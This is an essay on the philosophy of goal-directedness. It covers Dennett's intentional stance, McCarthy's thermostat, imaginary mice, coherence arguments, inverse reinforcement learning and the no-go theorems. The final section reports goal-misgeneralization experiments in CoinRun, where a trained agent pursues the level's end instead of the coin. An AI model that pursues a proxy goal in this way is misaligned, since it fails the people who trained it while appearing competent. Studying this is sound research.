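The principle of rationality often leaves several actions open. If two roads lead to the office, it allows either. Newell adds that an agent prefers an action that serves two of its goals, so someone who also has a letter to post will take the road that passes the post office. But this doesn't help when goals conflict. In Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", a king makes his daughter's lover open one of two doors. One hides a tiger, and the other hides a beautiful woman he will have to marry. The princess finds out which is which and signals a door to him, but the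 story ends without revealing what was behind it. Newell points out that a complete list of her knowledge and goals wouldn't determine which door she chose. She wants her lover to live, but she doesn't want to lose him to a rival, and she may have no higher goal that decides between the two. Her choice may be explainable only at a lower level.

Newell calls this limitation "radical incompleteness", because whole ranges of behaviour may be unpredictable at the knowledge level. In other cases, the principle predicts too much, because it treats an agent as knowing everything that follows from what it knows, which no person does. This approximation works well for predicting that people can find their own bedrooms or add up a column of numbers, but poorly for predicting whether they will remember a telephone number they have just looked up, or what they will make of a new set of mathematical axioms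 in a few minutes. In practice, people add rough facts about the mechanism, such as that humans forget things and think less well under stress. Newell believes these mixed models often work better than pure knowledge-level ones.

Some changes to a mechanism make no difference at the knowledge level. In *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, Dietterich distinguishes learning programs that come to know more from those that only become more efficient. Suppose a route-finding program learns to search its map twice as fast. Its code or stored data must have changed, but its destination and map still explain its routes, unless it was previously running out of time.

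### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Newell thought he and Dennett were describing the same class of systems. Dennett starts from the person making the prediction, who can adopt any of three strategies, or "stances". His main example is a chess-playing computer.

| Stance | What the prediction relies on | What can make it fail | Who would use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | The computer's physical state and the laws of nature | Missing information or too much calculation | Someone repairing it |
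| Design | The program, and the assumption that every part works | A broken part | Someone redesigning it |
| Intentional | Its goals, its information and the assumption that it is well designed | A broken part or a weakness in the program | Its opponent |

In principle, one could predict a chess computer's next move from the physical stance by following the electricity through every circuit. Dennett calls this a "pointless and herculean labor", though the same stance is ideal for predicting that an unplugged computer will do nothing. From the design stance, one would work through the program's instructions. According to Dennett, the best chess programs were by 1971 too complicated for even their designers to predict this way, so an opponent did best to ask what the most rational move would be. For example, if the computer can safely take a queen with a pawn, it will probably do so.

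Dennett calls the computer "rational" only in the sense that it is well designed for achieving its goals under the rules of chess. He does not claim that it really has beliefs and desires. People who prefer to speak of its stored information and objectives will make the same calculation and predict the same move. He treats the choice of stance as practical, and a person can switch from one to another without contradiction. Newell disagreed. He held that the knowledge level exists in the machine, just as the circuit level does, whether or not anyone finds it a useful point of view.

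Dennett's intentional stance explains behaviour by referring to beliefs and goals, which takes intelligence for granted. He compares this to a loan that somebody eventually has to repay by finding a mechanism that produces the intelligence. For example, he predicts that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. The prediction is surely correct, but it would be just as good for Martians who could talk to us. Since the method works whatever the mechanism, its success isn't evidence of how mathematicians multiply.

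### A thermostat with three beliefs

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) gives several reasons to describe a program in terms of beliefs and goals even when a complete listing of it is available. The program's current state may be impossible to observe. Simulating the program together with its surroundings might be a billion times too slow. Some general statements about its behaviour don't follow from any finite number of simulations. And a person can often correct a fault by working out which false belief the program has, then reading only enough of the code to find where that belief came from.

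None of these reasons applies to a thermostat, and McCarthy admits that people can understand thermostats without ascribing beliefs to them. He does it anyway, partly as a provocation. His thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribes three possible beliefs to it, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on.

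A description of a thermostat's beliefs and goal becomes more useful when it covers many thermostats. One may measure temperature with a metal strip that bends and another with an electronic sensor, but the same three beliefs and one goal fit both. McCarthy observes that the beliefs and goal vary less across possible thermostats than the mechanisms for measuring temperature do.

He also tries to limit such descriptions. If two sets of beliefs account for a machine's behaviour equally well, he prefers the smaller one, so he ascribes no beliefs to a stone. Complexity isn't his criterion, since he finds it hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to a car, which is far more complicated than a thermostat.

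### Three mice and a fence

The same goal can explain the behaviour of thermostats with different mechanisms because the thermostats behave alike. Three imaginary mice illustrate what happens when systems with different mechanisms stop behaving alike. Each mouse starts in the middle of a large floor marked out in squares, with cheese four squares to the left or right.

- The first mouse follows a fixed rule. If the smell of cheese is stronger on the left, it takes four steps left, and otherwise it takes four steps right.
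- The second follows the smell. It keeps moving to whichever neighbouring square smells strongest, and it stops when no neighbouring square smells stronger than its own.
- The third plans. It works out from the smell where the cheese must be, looks for obstacles, and takes the shortest open route.

"It wants the cheese and can smell which side it is on" predicts all three mice perfectly. Even after a thousand trials, an observer who recorded only their paths could not tell which mouse was which. But suppose the experimenter now changes the floor.

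| Situation | Fixed rule | Smell-follower | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese four squares away, nothing in between | Gets the cheese | Gets the cheese | Gets the cheese |
| Cheese five squares away | Stops one square short | Gets the cheese | Gets the cheese |
| A solid wall, with the smell drifting round its ends | Stops at the wall | Goes round | Goes round |
| A wire fence, with the smell passing straight through | Stops at the fence | Stops at the fence | Goes round |

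The wire fence is three squares wide and stands across the direct route, two squares from where the mice start. After one step, the smell-follower is next to the fence and three squares from the cheese. A step to the side would put it about 3.2 squares away, where the smell is weaker, so it stays where it is. The planner walks round the end of the fence and reaches the cheese in eight steps.

The mice had different policies, but these produced the same behaviour on an open floor with the cheese four squares away. The goal explanation was independent of the mechanism only in circumstances where the mechanisms led to the same actions. An observer can't tell from the goal how wide that range of circumstances is, and has to find out by changing the circumstances or examining the mechanisms.

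Dennett uses a similar case against the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who wanted to explain behaviour by stimuli and responses, without goals. Suppose someone trains a mouse to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose, then moves the bar an inch farther away. If the mouse had learned only a bodily movement, it would take four steps and jab its nose into the air. Dennett expects a real mouse to take a fifth step. That would show that the mouse isn't just repeating a fixed movement, but not whether it follows a smell or plans.

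A defender of goal explanations could say that the smell-follower stops at the fence because it doesn't know there is a way round. This is fair, since what a system can detect is part of the explanation. The mouse with the fixed rule is harder to explain this way, because it would have to believe that cheese is always four squares away and that pushing against a fence will get it through. These "beliefs" just restate its rule. Dennett acknowledges that as an observer finds more irrationality in a system, intentional predictions become so cumbersome that the observer ends up using the design stance.

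Mistakes reveal the mechanism for the same reason. If the planner relies on an old map, it may walk round a fence that somebody removed yesterday, which the smell-follower would never do. Both want the cheese, so their goal can't explain the difference.

Knowing the mechanism matters even more when explaining a breakdown. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house became too hot, he considered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken. A controller was trying to shut off the hot water but couldn't because a valve had stuck. Thinking about goals and beliefs gave him a sensible list of possible causes, and "trying but failing" describes the fault well, but it took a plumber to find the stuck valve.

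### Are goals the core of agency?

Despite these limits, goal explanations cover an impressive variety of systems. Someone could argue from this that goals are central to agency even though the textbook's definition leaves them out:

1. Sensing and acting don't single agents out, because almost every program and device does both in some sense.
2. Goals explain why a system does one thing and not another, and they continue to do so as circumstances change.
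3. They do this for people, animals, firms and machines, whose mechanisms have little in common.
4. Whatever explains the pattern that agents share is the core of agency.

Therefore, goals are the explanatory core of agency.

Russell and Norvig could accept that sensing and acting don't single out agents but deny that this is a problem, since they never meant their definition to separate agents from everything else. One could also reply that sensing and acting would single out agents if we defined them more strictly, so that a diver acts but a person who falls off a cliff doesn't. Goals may also fail to single out agents, unless something limits which goals an observer can attribute.

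The second premise leaves out beliefs. Dennett points out that unless a man wants to stay dry, his standing under a tree isn't a sign that he believes it is raining. Likewise, his wish to stay dry doesn't predict that he will stand under the tree unless he believes it is raining.

*The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology* (McGregor and Chrisley, 2020) illustrates the problem with the Sally–Anne test from developmental psychology. A doll called Sally puts a marble in a box and leaves. While she is away, another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a different box. Children are asked where Sally will look for it when she comes back. Someone who reasons only from her goal will expect her to do whatever would actually get her the marble, and so will choose the new box. Many young children give this answer. The correct answer is the old box, because Sally doesn't know that the marble has moved.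 Reasoning from her goal without her beliefs therefore gives a wrong prediction, rather than no prediction.

A defender of the second premise can reply that goals are the more stable part of the explanation. Newell similarly says that an agent's goals are relatively stable, while its knowledge is largely about surroundings that the observer can see. As the cheese moves, the mouse's information changes but its goal doesn't, so the goal unites the separate explanations. This reply works for the mouse, but not in general. If ten drivers hear the same traffic report and head for ten different places, their goals explain the differences. But if they are all going to the same station by different roads, the differences probably come from what they have heard about the traffic. Which factor matters more depends on what we want to explain, and the second premise is true only of goals and information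 together.

The third premise is most plausible when it concerns prediction. McCarthy talks about the beliefs of dogs, corporations and thermostats, and anyone who knows that an airline wants to make a profit can predict that it will probably drop a route that loses money. But the same goal may be compatible with quite different explanations. The airline's managers may have calculated the loss. Or they may have ignored it, but most airlines that keep such routes go bankrupt, so those that remain are mostly the ones that dropped them. Some managers may even want the largest possible airline, whatever it earns. Okasha's doubt about goals in biology applies here too, since understanding how one of these systems reaches its goal may not help us understand the others. A defender can answer that any explanation that leaves out the mechanism has this limitation, and that it is acceptable when we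 only need a prediction.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Gravity explains why people, animals and machines all fall when they step off a cliff, but it isn't central to being any of those things. The premise must therefore be about a pattern distinctive of agents, and people disagree about which one.

Autonomy is one rival to goals as the mark of an agent. Suppose somebody is steering Rosenblueth and Wiener's man-chasing car by remote control. The goal of hitting the man explains every turn the car makes, yet most people would say that the agent is the person holding the controls. A goal can explain a movement without showing whose goal it is, so to find the agent we have to ask where the choices come from, which is a question about autonomy.

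On another rival view, an agent acts for reasons, which means it takes something to count in favour of an action and acts because of it. Philosophers usually have this in mind when they use "agent" in the narrow sense. A person who visits a sick friend may act for a reason, but a thermostat doesn't, although its goal explains when it switches the heater on. Someone who holds this view can agree that goals help to explain what both do and still deny that the thermostat is an agent.

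The argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that goals and information are central to explaining what many agents do. It doesn't show that having a goal is what makes something an agent. Russell and Norvig's definition is compatible with both points.

### Whether a goal is a cause

A person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without acting for that reason. For example, a woman might go to a party where she expects good food and her brother's company. She likes both, but she goes only to see her brother. Either goal would make it sensible to go, so an observer who reasons from goals to actions could predict from either one that she will go, even though the food is not her reason for going.

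The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) that the reason a person acts on differs from her other reasons because it causes the action. If a woman wants both to see her brother and to eat good food, but acts only in order to see him, then only that wish caused her action. If Davidson was right, explaining a human action by its goal makes a claim about what caused it, although the explanation leaves out almost all the details. In the same way, somebody who blames a fire on a dropped cigarette makes a causal claim without describing the chemistry.

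Dennett's 1971 account of the intentional stance doesn't require this, because the stance is a method of prediction and its success doesn't depend on any particular internal state. He can still explain much of the difference between the woman's two possible goals, seeing her brother and eating well. If she stays at home when her brother cancels but goes anyway when the caterer cancels, we could have predicted both from the goal of seeing her brother, but neither from the goal of eating well. Davidson and Dennett disagree about the reason only when two goals lead to the same predictions in every circumstance that anyone could arrange. On Davidson's view, one of them may still be the real reason, but it is hard to see what could make that true on Dennett's.

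In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explains what he thinks a successful prediction reveals about the world. He counts a pattern as real if some description of the data that uses it is shorter than the full list, whether or not anybody ever finds that description. His example is a set of pictures made of 900 black or white dots, in which a program has printed five black bars and then added random errors. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, describing the bars and listing the exceptions is much shorter, because each exception takes only ten bits to identify, or 90 bits in total. The saving shrinks as the errors increase, and in the worst picture the bars are invisible and there is no saving.

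Beliefs and goals pass a test of this kind by a wide margin. If someone throws a brick at a man, we can easily predict from his beliefs and goals that he will duck. Nobody could predict this by tracing the light from the brick to his eyes and the signals from his eyes to his muscles.

Dennett's best example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A simple rule determines each cell's next state from its present state and how many of its eight neighbours are on. In principle, somebody could build a general-purpose computer out of trillions of these cells and make it play chess. An observer could see the whole mechanism and use the rule to predict every cell perfectly. But an observer who realised that the cells were playing chess could predict the next move with far less work by looking for the best one. So even complete knowledge of a mechanism doesn't make a goal explanation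 false or useless.

Dennett argues that whoever discovers a predictive pattern like this has discovered a causal power. In a footnote, he imagines a restaurant with a "Free Lunch" sign in its window and compares how many people it would draw in New York and in Tokyo. The sign will attract more people where more of them can read it, and changing its meaning will make a bigger difference than changing its lettering. Anyone could test this by varying the sign and counting the customers, which is how people usually establish causes. The regularity is easy to state in terms of what passers-by believe and want, but almost impossible in terms of what happens in their nervous systems.

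The example gives good reason to think that beliefs and goals can appear in causal explanations. It doesn't fully answer Davidson, who wanted to know which goal led a particular person to act on a particular occasion. Counting customers can't establish whether one of them came in for the lunch or to get out of the rain.

### How real the pattern is

Philosophers who agree that this way of predicting people works extremely well still disagree about what it describes. Dennett ranks five positions from most to least realist about beliefs. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures that match them, like sentences in an internal language. Davidson and Dennett both think that a pattern in behaviour is enough to make beliefs real, although Davidson is the stronger realist. Richard Rorty held that the pattern exists only in the observer's interpretation. Paul Churchland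 expected neuroscience to find a much better pattern, which would lead people to conclude that beliefs do not exist.

Against Rorty, Dennett points out that nobody has ever become rich by betting on the patterns astrologers see, while people who bet on predictions based on beliefs and goals usually win. Against Churchland, he argues that a more accurate description from neuroscience might be too cumbersome for anyone to want to use.

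Dennett's disagreement with Davidson is subtler. Davidson compared two different but equally good interpretations of a person to temperatures in Fahrenheit and Celsius, which express the same facts on different scales. Dennett thinks two such interpretations can really conflict. He imagines that Brown and Jones each have a theory of what Ella believes and wants. They agree about most things, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if she does, Jones may do just as well as Brown over many other predictions, with each treating his own failures as noise. Dennett holds that there may then be no further fact that makes either theory the true one.

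This is a surprising claim about suicide, and it is also where Dennett's realism is weakest. If two conflicting patterns can be equally real, calling a goal a real pattern doesn't rule out a different goal that fits the same behaviour. McAllister raised a related difficulty about science in general, where data contain many patterns and researchers need some way to tell which are evidence of a phenomenon.

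Goal explanations don't need Fodor's further claim that a pattern in behaviour is produced by a similar pattern in the brain. According to *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett's essay "True Believers", Dennett regards it as beyond serious doubt that there is an objective pattern in behaviour, and says that a person can accept this while doubting Fodor's claim. For example, the three mice shared a pattern of behaviour on the open floor but had nothing similar inside.

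### The ball and the blob

McGregor and Chrisley complain that Dennett's account is circular. He defines the intentional stance as treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, then says that to have beliefs is to be predictable from that stance. To avoid the circle, they try to show that a scientist with no concept of a mind would arrive at something like beliefs and goals by ordinary physical reasoning.

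In an imaginary experiment, a ball rolls down a rugged slope and drops out of one of two chutes, which are 10 cm apart. A small blob sits on the floor in front. In over 90% of trials, the blob is under the correct chute within five seconds. The scientist doesn't know how the blob works and has no record of its path, only of its top speed and where it ends up.

The scientist can still predict where the blob will be after three seconds. Suppose its top speed is 2 cm per second. In the remaining two seconds it can travel at most 4 cm, but the line halfway between the chutes is 5 cm from each of them. To arrive on time, the blob must already be on the correct side of the line. McGregor and Chrisley call this "temporal interpolation", because the scientist fills in the middle of the journey from its beginning and its expected end.

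They also calculate how reliable the prediction is. In 50 of 100 hypothetical trials, the ball starts in a way that normally leads to the left chute. The ball takes an unexpected chute in one trial of the 100, and the blob ends up under the wrong chute in ten. These exceptions can send the blob to the right in at most 11 of the 50 trials, so it goes left in at least 39 of them, or 78%.

So far, the scientist has needed something like a goal but nothing like a belief. Now suppose that a lid closes over the slope after the ball has started, and a magnet inside diverts the ball to the other chute. The box is lined with lead and hangs in a vacuum, so the scientist thinks the magnet can't affect the blob until the ball comes out. If so, the blob must move as it would have without the magnet, and it will head for the wrong chute. The simplest way to predict its path is to work out which movements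 would have put it under the ball if nobody had used the magnet. That imaginary situation serves as a false belief, and being under the ball serves as a goal.

This account improves on Dennett's because it specifies when it is useful to attribute beliefs and goals to a system, without assuming that the system has a mind. The blob's final position must be easier to describe than the conditions that lead to it, and the scientist must know which outside events can reach the blob. McGregor and Chrisley present the argument as heuristic and decline to draw any conclusion about what beliefs or goals the blob itself has.

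The scientist can infer the middle of the blob's path from its final position, but that position doesn't cause the movement. In the same way, a surveyor can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Whatever moves the blob must already be present when it sets off. The goal explanation is causal only if something in the blob, or in how it responds to the ball, makes it tend toward that final position.

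The magnet example also shows that a goal explanation still needs some causal information. The scientist can ignore what happens inside the blob, but she has to know what can affect it from outside. Similarly, a captain who releases a noisy decoy needs to know whether the torpedo tracks sound, because its goal of hitting the ship isn't enough to predict whether it will follow the decoy.

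## Why almost any behaviour fits some goal

Whatever a mouse does, there is some utility function by which it did the best thing possible, so an observer can always find a goal that makes sense of its behaviour. The same is true of a clock, a payroll program or a broken thermostat. We therefore learn almost nothing about a system from the fact that its behaviour fits some goal.

### A utility function for each mouse

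For any deterministic policy, we can define a utility function that gives 1 point for the action the policy specifies after each percept sequence and 0 for every other action. The policy earns the maximum at every step, so no policy can do better.

For the mouse in the corridor, the recipe gives each of the four policies the following points.

| Policy | Cheese left, moves left | Cheese left, moves right | Cheese right, moves left | Cheese right, moves right |
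|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward the cheese | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Away from the cheese | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each policy scores 1 on average by its own row. The policy that always does the opposite scores 0 by that row, and the other two score 1/2.

We can describe each of these utility functions in a few words, such as "wants the cheese" or "wants to be at the left end", so they don't look strange. The two-square vacuum world is a better illustration, because nearly all of its three-step policies mix sucking, moving and doing nothing in no pattern. The recipe supplies a utility function for every one of them, but the function only repeats the policy's table with points attached. An observer must already know what the vacuum would do after a new percept sequence to work out which action earns the point. By contrast, an observer told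 that "it wants the cheese" can predict a right turn they haven't seen yet.

Random policies also fit a utility function, but other policies fit the same function equally well. The mouse that heads toward the cheese with probability 0.8 has an expected utility of 0.8a + 0.2b, where a is the value of moving toward the cheese and b is the value of the other move. If a is larger, the mouse would do better by always heading toward the cheese, and if b is larger, by never doing so. Its policy is therefore optimal only if a and b are equal, in which case every other policy is optimal too.

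### A robot that only twitches

The recipe matters for an argument about rational choice. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences among gambles meet a few conditions, we can represent that person as maximising expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Coherence arguments defend such conditions by pointing out what people lose if they break them. Suppose a woman will always pay a penny to swap tea for coffee, coffee for cocoa, and cocoa for tea. If she starts with tea, after three swaps she has tea again and is three pence poorer.

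In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah rejects some people's inference that a sufficiently capable AI system must pursue goals because it wouldn't waste money. One of his examples is a robot that constantly twitches. It maximises a utility function that gives a point for each twitch, yet few people would call it goal-directed. Nobody can exploit it for money either, since it doesn't trade. Even the tea drinker would be coherent if she valued the cycle of swaps, because a utility function over whole histories can assign points to the swaps themselves.

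Shah's argument is valid, but its conclusion is modest, since people may still build goal-directed systems for other reasons. Shah also expects a system that explicitly stores a utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function has to be fairly simple for someone to write down. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls the argument technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour.

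Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah. Some such force is plausible, though a force is weaker than an entailment. A woman who notices that she has paid three pence for her own tea may well change her preferences, but only if she minds losing the money. The pressure therefore comes partly from something she already cares about, and the twitching robot would be under no such pressure.

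### A success signal that the system can't see

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* states the general observation as theorems, and McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove them in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*. Their observer knows a system's complete policy and can choose which beliefs, as well as which goal, to attribute to it.

The observer does this by imagining an environment. At each step, the imagined environment takes in the system's action and returns a percept and a signal, either "success" or "nothing". The system receives only the percept. If no other policy would be more likely than the system's to produce at least one success, the observer may treat the system as a perfectly rational agent that believes it is in this environment and is trying to succeed. The imagined environment needn't resemble the real one, so an observer could treat the mouse as believing that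 it is at sea.

Every system fits at least one environment of this kind. The simplest example is an environment in which success is impossible, which the second paper calls "doom". Every policy there has zero probability of success, so all policies are optimal. Any behaviour is therefore perfectly rational for a system that believes it is bound to fail.

A stricter observer might therefore require that the system's policy be the only optimal one in some environment. All deterministic policies pass this test, and no others do.

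To show that every deterministic policy passes, McGregor and colleagues construct an environment where only a system that keeps following the policy can keep succeeding. Percepts arrive at random, and each step has a 3/4 chance of success if the system has followed the policy exactly up to that point. After the first departure, success is impossible. A system that never departs has a (1/4)ⁿ chance of going n steps without a success. This shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the system eventually succeeds with probability 1. A system whose first action is wrong gets only one chance, and succeeds with probability 3/4. If there are two possible percepts and the system goes wrong at the second step after just one of them, it fails only when that percept arrives and neither step brings success, which has probability 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/32. Every other departure also carries some risk of failure,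 so the original policy is the only one that is certain to succeed.

The 3/4 could be any probability between 0 and 1, as long as success never becomes certain at any step. Otherwise, the system could do anything after that step and still be optimal.

Random policies fail the test because each is a mixture of others. In any imagined environment, the mouse that heads toward the cheese four times in five has a success probability equal to 0.8 times that of "toward" plus 0.2 times that of "away". An average can't be higher than both of its inputs, so at least one of those two policies does at least as well as the mixture.

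Systems with limited memory are an exception, which McGregor and colleagues illustrate with a version of a puzzle from game theory. A driver wants to leave a motorway at the second of infinitely many identical exits but can't remember whether any have gone by. If the driver turns off at each exit with probability p, the chance of leaving at the second is (1 − p)p, which is highest, at 1/4, when p is 1/2. Turning off at random with probability 1/2 is therefore the single best policy among those that need no memory.

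Requiring the attributed beliefs to change sensibly as percepts come in doesn't exclude any of the stranger interpretations for systems without such limits. If a policy is optimal for an imagined environment, then after any step the rest of the policy is optimal for the rest of the environment, once the observer has updated it by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence. Unusually, this update also assumes that success hasn't happened yet. Suppose a system has probably succeeded already, and action A would then bring a second success. There is a one-in-ten chance that it hasn't succeeded, and then it needs action B. It should choose B, because a second success adds no value.

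*Formalising the intentional stance 1* calls the result about deterministic policies "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". The only special feature of optimal behaviour is that it is deterministic, and a clock's behaviour is deterministic too, so this feature can't be used to recognise agents. The paper acknowledges that its framework can't rank one interpretation above another. The punishing environment amounts to a belief that one must act exactly as one does or fail, and the paper suggests that explaining a real agent by such a belief will rarely if ever be fruitful. It points to limits on memory and other resources as a way to pick out the useful interpretations. The framework also can't distinguish beliefs that describe the same facts, such as that a jar holds seven biscuits and that the square of the number of biscuits in it is 49.

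### The mouse that hates cheese

In these theorems, the observer can fit a goal to almost any behaviour largely because they can also invent the environment. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour, usually treats the environment as known. It represents the goal as a reward function, which assigns points to what happens at each step.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterise all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. These always include the function that is zero everywhere. If the mouse gets 0 points whether or not it reaches the cheese, all four policies score 0, so all are optimal. A constant reward of 5 would also make them all optimal.

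Even with an ordinary reward function, every behaviour can be optimal if the agent's choices don't affect the outcome. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) imagine removing the cheese from a mouse's maze. A mouse that wanders at random then pursues cheese as well as any mouse could. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up in it whichever way it turns, so again no choice is better than another. Optimal behaviour is therefore evidence of a goal only if some other behaviour would have served that goal worse.

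To address this, Ng and Russell looked for a reward function under which the observed policy outscores the alternatives by the largest possible margin. They added a penalty that, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, favours simple functions with rewards in only a few states. The margin does rule out the zero function. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and cheese is worth 1, the "toward" policy outscores the next-best policies by 1/2, whereas the zero function gives a margin of 0. But every row of the table of points above also gives its own policy a margin of 1/2, so the margin alone can't rule out a reward function that someone has tailored to the behaviour.

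So far the mouse has been choosing well by its own standards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption, because people often choose badly and do so in systematic ways. They split a policy into a reward function and a "planner", which is whatever turns the reward function into actions. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese might

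- want cheese and choose the best available action,
- hate cheese and choose the worst available action by its own standards,
- want nothing and follow a fixed rule to go where the cheese is.

The third planner would produce the same behaviour whatever the mouse wanted, so any reward function is compatible with the policy. Watching the mouse for longer can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the whole policy and the environment perfectly.

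We do face milder versions of the choice in the perverse mouse joke. A man who keeps losing to his young daughter at draughts may want to win but play badly, or he may be a good player who is letting her win.

### Preferring simple goals

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that we can't rule out the perverse mouse by preferring the simplest account. They measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. A programmer can turn "wants cheese, chooses the best" into "hates cheese, chooses the worst" just by adding two minus signs, so the two accounts are about equally complex.

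The account in which the mouse wants nothing is always among the simplest. Applying a planner to a reward function takes very little code, so the policy is hardly more complex than the simplest pair of planner and reward function that produces it. Adding "wants nothing" to the policy takes little more. A realistic account of a person would have to be longer, because it would also specify which of the person's choices are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the size of that bias for each product.

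Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally for this last step and state it as a conjecture. The results also depend on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the realistic account is the single character "0". Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, in which simple operations such as adding a minus sign need only short programs.

Simplicity is a better test when we want one account of many systems. If mice, dogs and taxi drivers all do what their information suggests will achieve their goals, we can describe that planner once and then add only a goal for each. "Wants the cheese" is much shorter than a rule for everything a mouse does, which is a good reason to reject the account in which each creature wants nothing and follows its own rule. It is not a reason to reject the perverse account, in which all creatures want the reverse of what we thought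 and choose the actions that serve their goals worst, because that account is about as simple.

Those two accounts predict the same behaviour, but someone who wants to help the mouse needs to know which is right to decide whether to bring cheese or take it away. Natural selection can't show which is right either, because it acts on what mice do, and a mouse fitting either account would eat the same cheese. Armstrong and Mindermann are concerned with machines that will infer what people want and then act on it. They cite a proof that if a machine knows nothing about the true reward function, then whatever it does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the worst possible shortfall.

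People nevertheless judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about what is roughly rational and which wishes are likely. Anyone who takes Dennett's intentional stance makes such an assumption openly by treating a system as rational. This rules out the perverse mouse, but only by assumption.

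### Allowing only goals about outcomes

The example of awarding points for twitching suggests a different restriction. We could require a goal to depend only on how the world turns out, not on the actions that led there. If a twitch doesn't affect the outcome, no goal of this kind makes twitching better than keeping still.

How much this restriction excludes depends on how finely we describe outcomes. Suppose the only two outcomes are that the mouse gets the cheese, worth a, and that it doesn't, worth b. The "toward" policy scores a, the "away" policy scores b, and both one-sided policies score (a + b)/2. That is the highest score only if a and b are equal, when all the policies tie, so no goal singles out "always left". But if the outcome includes where the mouse ends up, the goal of being at the left end does single it out. The restriction doesn't specify whether the mouse's position is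 part of the outcome, so someone has to decide.

The restriction also excludes some goals that people clearly have. A dancer may finish where she began, and a runner who wants to win fairly cares about more than who crosses the line first. Shah similarly argues that utility functions that depend only on a snapshot of the world can't capture everything we are interested in, and that we have no reason to assume an AI system's utility function will take this form. The restriction is too narrow as a rule for what can be a goal. It is more useful as advice to try goals about outcomes first, since those are the goals that let us predict that a system will reach the same outcome by a new route.

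### What the frog is after

Behaviour may fit several goals even if we consider only simple goals about outcomes. A frog that flicks out its tongue and swallows a passing fly could be trying to catch flies, food, or small dark moving things. None of these goals is contrived, as the zero reward function is, and in an ordinary pond all three lead to the same behaviour.

Philosophers discuss the frog mainly as a problem about what its inner states represent. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* says a theory faces the indeterminacy problem if it allows several contents for a mental state where science and common sense allow only one. Its example is a set of neurons whose activity might represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, one family of theories holds that content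 depends at least partly on functions, such as the function of the system that uses the representation. But the tongue helped the frog's ancestors survive by catching things that were small and dark, were flies, and were food, so its function seems to fit all three descriptions.

If we fired a pellet past the frog, the frog might well snap at it. That would show that it can flick its tongue when no fly or other food is present. But it wouldn't show that the frog is after small dark things, because it might be after food and have mistaken the pellet for some. The goal we attribute to a system depends on what we think it can detect, so any experiment on its goal is partly a test of its senses.

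Rajcic and Søgaard raise the same difficulty for the mouse. It may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, perhaps even cream cheese, and it may want to eat now or to secure the cheese and eat later. We can always add another condition to a description of the goal, and they see no general way to decide between the longer description and the shorter one. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure and indicates only how well a formal model fits the system.

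That conclusion seems too strong. We can find out whether the mouse would accept cream cheese by offering it some, and the answer won't depend on who is asking. Some differences could never show up in the mouse's behaviour, such as whether it wants cheese or cheese-that-isn't-on-the-Moon, but we may not need to settle those. Bergman (2024) similarly accepts that a theory of mental content can leave some contents indeterminate, and takes up the harder task of working out how much indeterminacy is acceptable. It matters little if a theory leaves open whether a frog is after flies or food, but anyone looking after a mouse needs a theory that can settle whether it loves or hates cheese.

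### Moving the coin

Two goals can lead to the same behaviour in some circumstances and different behaviour in others. A well-known demonstration in machine learning uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent became good at getting there. Its behaviour fitted the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end equally well, and more levels of the same kind could not have distinguished the two.

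The experimenters then put the coin in random places, and the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end. They separately counted the levels in which the agent died or got stuck, because reaching neither the coin nor the end shows a lack of ability rather than a different goal.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the same result, then varied the training. When the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level during training, the agent learned to get coins anywhere in the level. This fairly small change was enough to separate the two goals, both for the agent and for an observer.

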